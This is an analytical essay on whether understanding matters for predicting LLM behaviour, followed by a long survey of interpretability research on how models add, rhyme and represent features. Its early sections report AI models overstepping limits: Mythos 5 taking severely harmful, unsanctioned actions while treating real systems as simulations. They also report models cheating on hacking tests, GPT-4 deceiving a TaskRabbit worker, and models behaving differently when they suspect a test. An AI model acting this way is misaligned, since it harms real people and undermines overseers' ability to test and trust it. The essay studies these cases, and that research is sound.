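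When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions. The researchers also edited the evidence and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It always abandoned the original route only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

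Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had a propensity to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but they could still count how often the model went ahead after each edit. This supports the premise that we can study propensities without settling questions about the mind.

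The same investigation shows that propensity for harmful action doesn't simply rise with capability. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, a later and more capable model. The exact rates should be treated with caution because the test software was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour.

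Training seems to explain part of the difference. Anthropic had prepared some training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded a model for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found the version trained without them more usable, and now considers the omission a mistake. In another simulation, modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, none of the production models attacked. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in ways that encourage cheating, and it attacked in 38% of runs.

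AISI similarly found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat on hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI describes these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

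The objection therefore defeats the argument as it stands, but a defender can repair the argument by replacing "capabilities" in the conclusion with "capabilities and propensities". The repaired argument still doesn't appeal to understanding. It is harder to apply, because developers can often measure what a model can do before they learn what it will do.

### Holbo's objection

In 2023 a story spread that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, by pretending to have poor eyesight. Yudkowsky saw it as a sign of worse to come. In *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023), the philosopher John Holbo suggested that GPT-4 had merely written half of a story about an AI escaping its limits, and that people had unknowingly acted out the rest. He granted that the result was just as consequential as if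 GPT-4 had really tried to trick someone, but he doubted that worse would follow.

Holbo made the point more clearly in a post the next day, *Do As Do Does, Part Deux*. He thought it reasonable that something that makes small plans that work, and is getting smarter fast, will probably soon make big plans that work. But it doesn't follow that something that only *seems* to make small plans will soon seem to make big ones. A painting of a child who makes small plans never turns into a painting of an adult, even though such a child tends to grow up into an adult who makes big plans.

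Holbo could accept that understanding makes no difference to the effects of a known action. His point is that it may help us forecast actions we have not yet seen:

P(new behaviour | past behaviour, understanding) ≠ P(new behaviour | past behaviour).

If he is right, we can't fully establish what a system will do without considering whether it understands, because tests cover only some of the situations it will meet.

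A reader called oldster replied that an LLM is more like a device that makes paintings than like a painting, and that such devices had been improving quickly. Holbo conceded that his analogy needed more work. The record since 2023 also favours his opponents, because apparent plans have become bigger. Mythos 5's plan was far longer than anything GPT-4 did with the captcha. The model alternated between writing out its reasoning and running commands, with no human taking a turn in between or playing the other part in the story.

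That doesn't refute Holbo, who said only that the forecast needed a separate argument. A trend can hold across the situations people have examined and fail in one they haven't. The network that predicted planets' orbits but not the forces on them is an example. If we had known that it had not learned Newton's law, we would have known where it would fail.

How much the objection matters depends on what understanding is. If it is the ability to handle new cases, it is itself a capability, and evaluators can look for it by testing more new cases. If it is a conscious grasp, someone would have to explain why an experience should make behaviour easier to forecast. Holbo's point is most convincing if understanding depends on internal structure, because a system that calculates and one that has memorised a table may give identical answers on a test but very different ones outside it.

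Anthropic met this problem in practice. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so past behaviour was a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do in one. The model did more harm than Anthropic expected, and if it failed to understand its situation, that failure made it more dangerous. Holbo had in mind the opposite surprise, because he doubted that a mere imitation of an actor would go on to do anything very ambitious.

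### Models that suspect a test

Tests of propensity are also unreliable if models behave differently when they suspect a test. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests will be informative about ordinary use only if they allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. This seems to bring understanding back into the argument, because testers must account for it when they measure propensity.

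Recent models very often consider that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This figure counts every case in which the model considered the possibility, even if it was unsure or acted no differently as a result.

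cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates noticing a test from changing one's behaviour because of it. Anthropic's own measure tries to capture something closer to the change. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect treating the situation as a test with a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts and Mythos 5.1 in 35%. As cheema complains, this still doesn't tell us whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

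OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because the models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

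Mythos 5 may have acted worse for a similar reason. In every run of Anthropic's simulated exercise in which it did something severely harmful, it treated the situation as fake in some way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises developers against disregarding such a result, even though the exercise really was a simulation. The paper examines a separate incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In simulated replications of that incident, the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Its claims to be in a simulation therefore don't excuse the behaviour, which the paper recommends treating as important evidence of misalignment.

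If a model suspects it is being tested, that is less of a problem for measuring capabilities, because a model might hide a skill but can't easily fake one. In AISI's hardest cyberattack test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through a simulated company network in just over five hours without human help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's warning that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

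The third premise is therefore sound for capabilities that a system has shown, but much weaker for propensities. Evaluators need to know whether a model can tell tests from real use and whether it acts on the difference. They can investigate this without deciding whether the model understands in any deeper sense, for instance by comparing its behaviour in both settings, as OpenAI did. But the comparison becomes harder as models get better at spotting artificial details in tests.

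### Guarding, predicting, blaming and moral standing

For guarding against a system, the capability argument works well. Capability and opportunity set a ceiling on the harm a system can do, and a developer can act on that ceiling before it knows the propensity. A precaution is worth its cost when

n × p × H > C,

where n is the number of runs, p the chance of an incident in each run, H the cost of an incident and C the cost of the precaution. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents, involving six runs. That is a rate of about one in 23,500, which sounds negligible. But n × p is still 6, so isolating the tests properly would have been worthwhile if it cost less than six break-ins. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether Claude understood what it was doing.

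To predict what a system will do, we need to know its propensities as well as its capabilities. Asking whether it understands can help if that leads us to internal structure that explains how it will handle unfamiliar cases. For example, a developer that reads "I am in a simulation" as a sincere belief will expect the model to stop when given better evidence, but Mythos 5 often didn't.

Blame is different again, because we usually blame people for what they knew or should have known. Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Criminal lawyers commonly use the word more narrowly, for being aware of a serious risk and disregarding it. Mythos 5 clearly showed the propensity, but it is much less clear that it was aware of the risk in the sense that blame requires. Its answers to questions about harm contradicted one another,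 and readings of its internal activity gave only weak evidence. Anyone who blames the model has to establish that awareness separately. As in the California suit against OpenAI, blaming the people around the model doesn't depend on whether the model was aware, and here people had misconfigured the exercise and chosen how to train the model.

The argument gives no support to claims about moral standing. Yudkowsky and Soares, who put great weight on capability, treat moral standing as a separate question. Their best guess is that today's systems are not conscious, though they say they grow less certain every year. VanRullen warns that people who wrongly believe a system is conscious may give up human company or even hurt themselves for its sake. Wrongly denying that a system is conscious may cause suffering on a large scale, and he adds that a capable system could become dangerous because people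 had mistreated it. The remedies conflict, because people making the first mistake need to hear that the system only seems conscious, while those making the second need to hear that it has a moral claim on them, and capability tests can't establish which message is true.

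## What the different kinds of engineering explanation explain

Tests cover only the situations someone has tried. Knowing why a system succeeds or fails helps to predict what it will do in other situations. People who say "we know how it works" claim to have that knowledge, but they may mean any of three things by the phrase.

A training explanation cites the data and objective that developers used to train the model. On this account, an LLM completes "36+59=" with "95" because text containing the sum usually continues that way, and training adjusted the weights to make such continuations probable. An architectural explanation cites the network's design. For example, a Transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can take only so many steps to work out a sum before it must start to answer. A mechanistic explanation traces the steps inside the trained network from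 the question to the answer.

Anthropic had training and architectural explanations of its models from the start, but its researchers had to run experiments to find out how one of them adds numbers.

### Marr's levels and Mayr's warbler

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that we have to explain any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which computes sums. It may use the same algorithm children learn at school, adding from right to left and carrying, but it carries out the steps with transistors instead of neurons.

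Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* puts next-token prediction at the computational level and argues that we know least about the algorithmic level in LLMs. Kelly compares calling an LLM a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved the valleys it did.

But a training objective doesn't fit neatly into Marr's scheme. Marr's computational level describes what a system computes now. A model that answers "36+59=" is computing a sum, even though training rewarded it for predicting the next token.

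Biologists distinguish between explanations of how an organism operates and explanations of how its traits arose. In 1961 Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started its migration on the night of 25 August. One answer, about how the bird operates, is that the days had grown shorter and cold air had moved in that night. Another, about how the trait arose, is that warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, so natural selection favoured birds that left. Both answers are correct. Two years later Niko Tinbergen divided the subject further into an animal's present mechanism, its development during its life, the survival value of what it does, and its evolutionary history.

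A training explanation describes how an ability arose, while architectural and mechanistic explanations describe how it operates now. But training also resembles the development of a single animal, because it changes one network step by step and researchers can watch it happen. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, recommends studying networks as they train, partly because researchers can then see whether one change always comes before another. Kelly gives the example of induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue a sequence it has seen before. They form in a sharp transition early in training, just as the model gets much better at learning from its prompt.

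### Four accounts of 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Four accounts of its answer differ in what they let us predict about a new sum, such as 47 + 28.

The next-token prediction explanation suggests that Haiku will probably get 47 + 28 right, because short sums are common in text, and that it will do worse on long sums that hardly anyone has written down. It doesn't show which wrong answers to expect, or whether the model calculates its answers or remembers them. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a large network could memorise them all.

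The explanation in terms of matrix multiplication is exact. If we carry out every multiplication for 47 + 28, we get Haiku's answer, including any mistake. But that is just running the model, and we learn nothing from the result about how Haiku would answer 48 + 28.

To give a mechanistic account, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku using units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced which features influenced which, then checked their findings by changing the activity inside Haiku itself. They found parallel pathways. One estimates the answer's rough size and ends in a feature for totals near 92. In another, which works out only the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for totals ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest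 to 92.

For 47 + 28, these pathways should give a last digit of 5 and an estimate around 75. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the answer will be right. A larger miss should produce 65 or 85, which is wrong by ten.

The mechanistic account also covers cases that don't look like sums. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

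Other interventions fitted less well. When the features for "ends in 6" were suppressed, Haiku answered 98 to the original sum, as if adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

The fourth account is Haiku's own. When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced its answer in that conversation and found the same pathways as before. Their explanation is that Haiku learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, but learned to add in a different way.

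If Haiku used the school method of carrying the one, it should get 47 + 28 right, or answer 65 when it forgets to carry. The parallel pathways can also produce 65, so we couldn't use that mistake to determine which account is correct. A sum with nothing to carry, like 41 + 32, is a better test, because the school method wouldn't explain an answer that is wrong by ten, but a bad estimate could.

Haiku described its method only after answering. When a model writes out the steps first, the digits it writes become part of its input, so it may really use the carried 1.

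### Where a sum goes wrong

Researchers have described addition differently in other models. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, represents a number as positions on several circles. The position on each circle gives the remainder after dividing by a certain number, such as 2, 5, 10 or 100. The model adds the remainders on each circle separately, so 36 + 59 would give 1 on the circle for 2, 0 on the circle for 5 and 5 on the circle for 10. It uses the same mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August, by converting August to 8, adding 6 and converting 14 back to February. The accompanying paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), traces the addition to 28 neurons in one layer.

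This may be much the same method as Haiku's described in different terms, since a number's position on the circle for 10 is its last digit. If the methods do differ, that supports Marr's point that knowing what a system computes doesn't tell us how it computes it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, used a mechanistic account to predict mistakes. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs to know what to carry into a column before it has written the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues define a column's carry potential as

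Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column has a carry potential of 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

They propose that the network has only a noisy estimate of Φ. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A true value of 1.51 will almost never come out below 1 or above 2, but a true value of 1.98 will come out above 2 about 34% of the time, making the digit one too high. Qwen's mistakes did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number. Its internal activity often still contained the information needed for the right digit, which Wen and colleagues used to detect and correct many mistakes while the model was writing.

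### Embers of Autoregression

Training explanations can look too easy, because someone can say that training made a model do whatever it does. People have made the same complaint about evolutionary explanations of animal behaviour. The best answer is to make a prediction that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, did this. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) They predicted that LLMs would be more accurate when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

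P(input | output) × P(output).

In a simple cipher, only one sentence could have produced the coded message, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence. But a network's estimates are imperfect, so several candidates remain, and the second factor favours the one that reads most like ordinary English.

McCoy and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as ROT13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. They took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by swapping in unlikely words of the same length, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled most of the words in those versions to make the least probable set. Anyone who knows the rule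 can decode all three kinds equally well.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences correctly and 13% of the least probable. Its mistakes also fit the reasoning. In a coded sentence about names, GPT-4 decoded "chanted for security reasons" as "changed for security reasons", a difference of one letter in the code. If the letters favoured "chanted" by 20 to 1, but "changed" was 100 times as probable in that sentence, the product would favour "changed" by 5 to 1.

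McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. The most common shifts in web text are 13, 3 and 1. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with those shifts, but less than 3% with any other shift. Tokenization probably didn't cause the failures, since the models could spell almost perfectly.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that learned statistically from text would probably behave in a similar way, so these results don't single out next-token prediction as the explanation. Training to predict text also can't alone explain why Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts where GPT-4 failed, because both models had that training. To explain the difference, we would need to know more about their training or look inside them.

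The prediction was that LLMs would find some cases harder than others, so better models can succeed on the hard cases without refuting it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared, but returned when the tasks got harder. Even when o1-preview scored almost perfectly on both the common and rare versions of a task, it sometimes used far more tokens on the rare one.

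McCoy and colleagues think o1 reflects both its training in reasoning and its training in text prediction. That is plausible, but an explanation with two opposing influences is harder to test, because it could fit almost any mix of progress and remaining weakness.

Later tests are less systematic, and none repeats the original comparison. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 could decode a shift cipher but kept doubting its answer because the output "does not make sense in English", which is what we would expect if P(output) still influenced it. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a rarer cipher that reverses the alphabet, but worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2026, Invent with Python showed newer chatbots reading a short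 ROT13 message, but this was an easy case because the cipher is common and the message was an ordinary question. An agent that can run code could avoid the problem, because a few lines of Python decode every shift equally well.

### "Next-token predictor" as one level

A system shaped by next-token prediction may do more than predict tokens, as Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped an LLM's weights, but we have to look inside the model to find out what those weights do.

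His best example is deciding where to break a line of text, a task that really is next-token prediction. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude does this by representing quantities such as the current character count as positions along spirals in a six-dimensional space, and comparing them by rotating the spirals. Nobody could have worked out this method from the training objective.

Alexander also claims that people are predictors in the same sense. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. Alexander calls this a very close analogue of LLM training, but "not exact". Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's learning the theory explains. An old objection is that a creature that wanted only to predict its sensory input would sit in a dark room, and the usual reply is that evolution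 gave animals other needs and expectations. A child can also choose where to look and find out what happens when it drops a cup, whereas a model in pretraining receives text that other people wrote.

The 36 + 59 example is also awkward for Alexander, who thinks that above the strange low-level machinery there is a level where people and AI systems both seem to be doing ordinary thinking. One of his examples is carrying the one. Haiku's explanation of its answer described carrying the one, but Haiku didn't compute the sum that way. Alexander's point about levels still holds despite these problems, because it doesn't depend on brains. It leaves open whether a lower-level explanation leaves any room for talk of understanding.

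### Tests for a good explanation

We can judge an explanation by whether it covers the cases we care about, predicts new ones, shows what would change if we altered a part of the system, and is small enough to use. The four accounts of Haiku's sum do well on different tests.

| Account | Cases covered | Prediction for a new sum | Effect of altering a part | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Everything the model learned in pretraining | Common sums go better than rare ones | Covers changes to the data or objective, but not to the finished model | A sentence |
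| Matrix multiplication | Everything | The exact answer, but only by running the model | Exact, but again only by running it | Billions of weights |
| Parallel pathways | Small sums, including hidden ones | Some errors of exactly ten | Mostly right, with exceptions | A diagram |
| Carrying the one | Sums of any length | Errors only where there is a carry | None, because the tracing found no such step | A sentence |

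Altering part of a network is often the most convincing way to test an explanation of it, but the results can mislead. Goodfire had to enlarge the circles in Llama to many times their natural size to change the model's answers, and calls its own explanation "compelling, but incomplete". A network might respond to such a large change in ways that reveal little about how it normally works.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper problem, in which a search for a feature succeeds even though the model doesn't use that feature. For example, a model that correctly writes "the man is" and "the keys are" might also contain a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no connection to anything later in the network. A researcher could search for a direction in the model's activity through which gender controls the verb. The search can find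 one by combining that neuron with the direction that controls singular and plural. Copying the value for "woman" into a sentence about a man then changes "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues found that a standard search method produced false features of this kind in real models, including in two-digit addition.

An explanation that passes an intervention test therefore still needs to predict results that were not used to find it. As one precaution, Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of changing them. It is also reassuring that a feature they had found in plain sums turned out to matter in the journal citation, a very different kind of text.

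How detailed an explanation we need depends on what we want to do. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with an unusual cipher needs only McCoy and colleagues' rule that rare tasks and improbable answers are riskier. A developer who wants to correct a model's sums as it writes them needs a more detailed explanation, like Wen and colleagues' account of the carry.

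## The claim that capabilities exceed mechanistic explanations

Wen and colleagues' account of the carry covers one step of one skill in a small model. The same model can translate and write software, and nobody has traced most of that in the same way. People who say that capabilities exceed mechanistic explanations often mean only this, but some of them mean more. The claim has three versions:

- Coverage: nobody has a mechanistic explanation for most of what LLMs do.
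- Prediction: LLMs gain capabilities that no explanation had led anyone to expect.
- Principle: for some capabilities, there is no explanation small enough for people to use.

Each version of the claim needs separate evidence. The coverage claim could be true now and false in ten years, but the principle claim, if true, will stay true no matter how good the tools become. Researchers could also learn to explain every capability after it appears and still fail to predict the next one.

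### A network that researchers fully explained

Mechanistic explanation works best on very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Numbers wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, where 0 follows 112, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network had a little over 200,000 weights, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

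The network learned to treat numbers as rotations. Its first step turns a and b into sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Its middle layers combine these using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Its last step gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer, 17, so its score is 5. One frequency alone would not be enough to separate it clearly from the wrong answers. At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as 17. But at k = 35 it scores −0.99, and its total over all five frequencies is only about 1.4.

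Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. When they replaced the network's final scores with a weighted version of the formula, the loss on unseen pairs fell. The formula therefore describes almost everything that helps the network add.

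The explanation doesn't automatically apply to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced different circuits, even though the task was the same.

Multiplication modulo a prime number seemed much harder to explain, because the networks appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers looked for patterns in these exponents instead of in the numbers themselves, they found that the network again used only a few frequencies.

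These studies show that people can fully explain a trained network, and that a network can look too tangled to explain merely because we have described it badly. But the researchers already knew the relevant mathematics and could write a one-line formula for the correct answer to every problem, which nobody can do for requests for legal advice.

### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

A commercial LLM is far harder to explain. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 came from circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues apply to one prompt at a time. They trained a substitute network with 30 million features. For each prompt, they add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce Haiku's activity, and they copy Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them. They then graph how the active features influence one another, remove weak links, and group related features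 by hand before testing the graph on Haiku itself.

For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku was using both a memorised shortcut and the two-step route.

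Their best-known result concerns rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers expected the model to choose its words one at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Haiku wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They also planted either "rabbit" or "green" as the new final word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

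"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned ahead in the rest, or the 30 million features used to study it may not have included ones for the words it planned.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, and an insight is much less than a full explanation, so this doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what Haiku does. They say that even in their successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The copied attention patterns are one reason. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in French, the graph can't show an important step that works by changing what the model attends to.

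They also warn against using the method to show that a model is safe. If they looked for signs of deception and found none, they would have learned little, because they could easily have missed the relevant computation.

Amodei's remark about not understanding "our own AI creations" dates from the following month, April 2025. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes the rest, in which he calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". *The Beauty of Something Grown* disputes that it is unprecedented, because people used steam engines long before they had the science of thermodynamics. The comparison is fair, but the builder of a steam engine knew what each valve was for, whereas researchers have had trouble even identifying the parts of an LLM.

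### Superposition

Identifying a network's parts first proved difficult when some neurons seemed to represent several things at once. InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, has a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons because each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons.

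*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The activity of the two neurons is a point on a plane, and the concepts are five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. To check for a concept, the network measures how far the activity points in that concept's direction. If only the concept "dog" is active, its reading is 1 and the readings for its two neighbours are cos 72°, or about 0.31, so the reading for "dog" is clearly the highest.

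Suppose "dog" and "heart" are both active, and "apple" lies between them. The readouts for "dog" and "heart" are each 1 + cos 144°, or about 0.19, while the readout for "apple" is 2 × 0.31, or 0.62. The network would wrongly detect an apple. Superposition therefore works well only if concepts that share neurons rarely occur together.

If superposition is common, a list of what each neuron responds to will be confusing, and researchers have to recover the underlying features first. The features in circuit tracing are meant to do this. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how early optimism about such features had faded by 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection.

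### Cammarata's essay

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to popularise the idea of superposition, argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that the field had misread its evidence. He re-examined the neuron for cats and cars and concluded that it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

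Cammarata thinks that most neurons with several apparent meanings developed through what he calls recursive generalisation. *I Can See Everything*, which quotes the essay at length, gives the example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings and found words containing "pr".

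He then audited Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counted each direction, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

The 90% and the earlier figure of 1.7%, which some readers compared, come from different models. In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI had managed to interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, with the help of modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in that same model.

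A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still have more than one meaning. If "V shapes" can count as one meaning that covers both cats and cars, we need a way to tell a concept the network uses from one that a person has invented to fit the examples. One test would be to write down the proposed meaning and then check whether it predicts the neuron's response to new examples.

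Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone, but form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. Most of those pairs won't matter, but we can't identify the ones that do from a list of single neurons.

So even if Cammarata is right, he has mainly shown that researchers can identify the parts, and a mechanistic explanation must also give the steps. He expects the steps to become easier to find as researchers understand more neurons, since each explanation limits what the neighbouring ones can be. That is plausible, but he calls his essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

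The coverage claim is therefore true by a wide margin. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that LLMs remain black boxes in general. Cammarata's results give some reason to think that the gap is due more to poor tools and too little effort than to the networks themselves, which matters for how long the claim will stay true.

### Forecasting loss and forecasting abilities

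Developers can forecast one result of training very well, which is the loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this curve to several hundred models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens of training text, and E, A and B are constants. Ten times as many weights cut the middle term by a little more than half, and ten times as much text cuts the last term by a little less than half. Such curves are called scaling laws. They describe a trend and say nothing about how a network achieves it.

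We can't predict which abilities a model will have from a forecast of its loss. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, which found that LLMs' scores on many benchmarks jumped with scale even though their loss fell smoothly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it, smaller ones didn't, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

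Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right independently with probability p, and gets credit only if all ten are right. Its expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A graph of the scores would show a sudden jump even though the model improved gradually.

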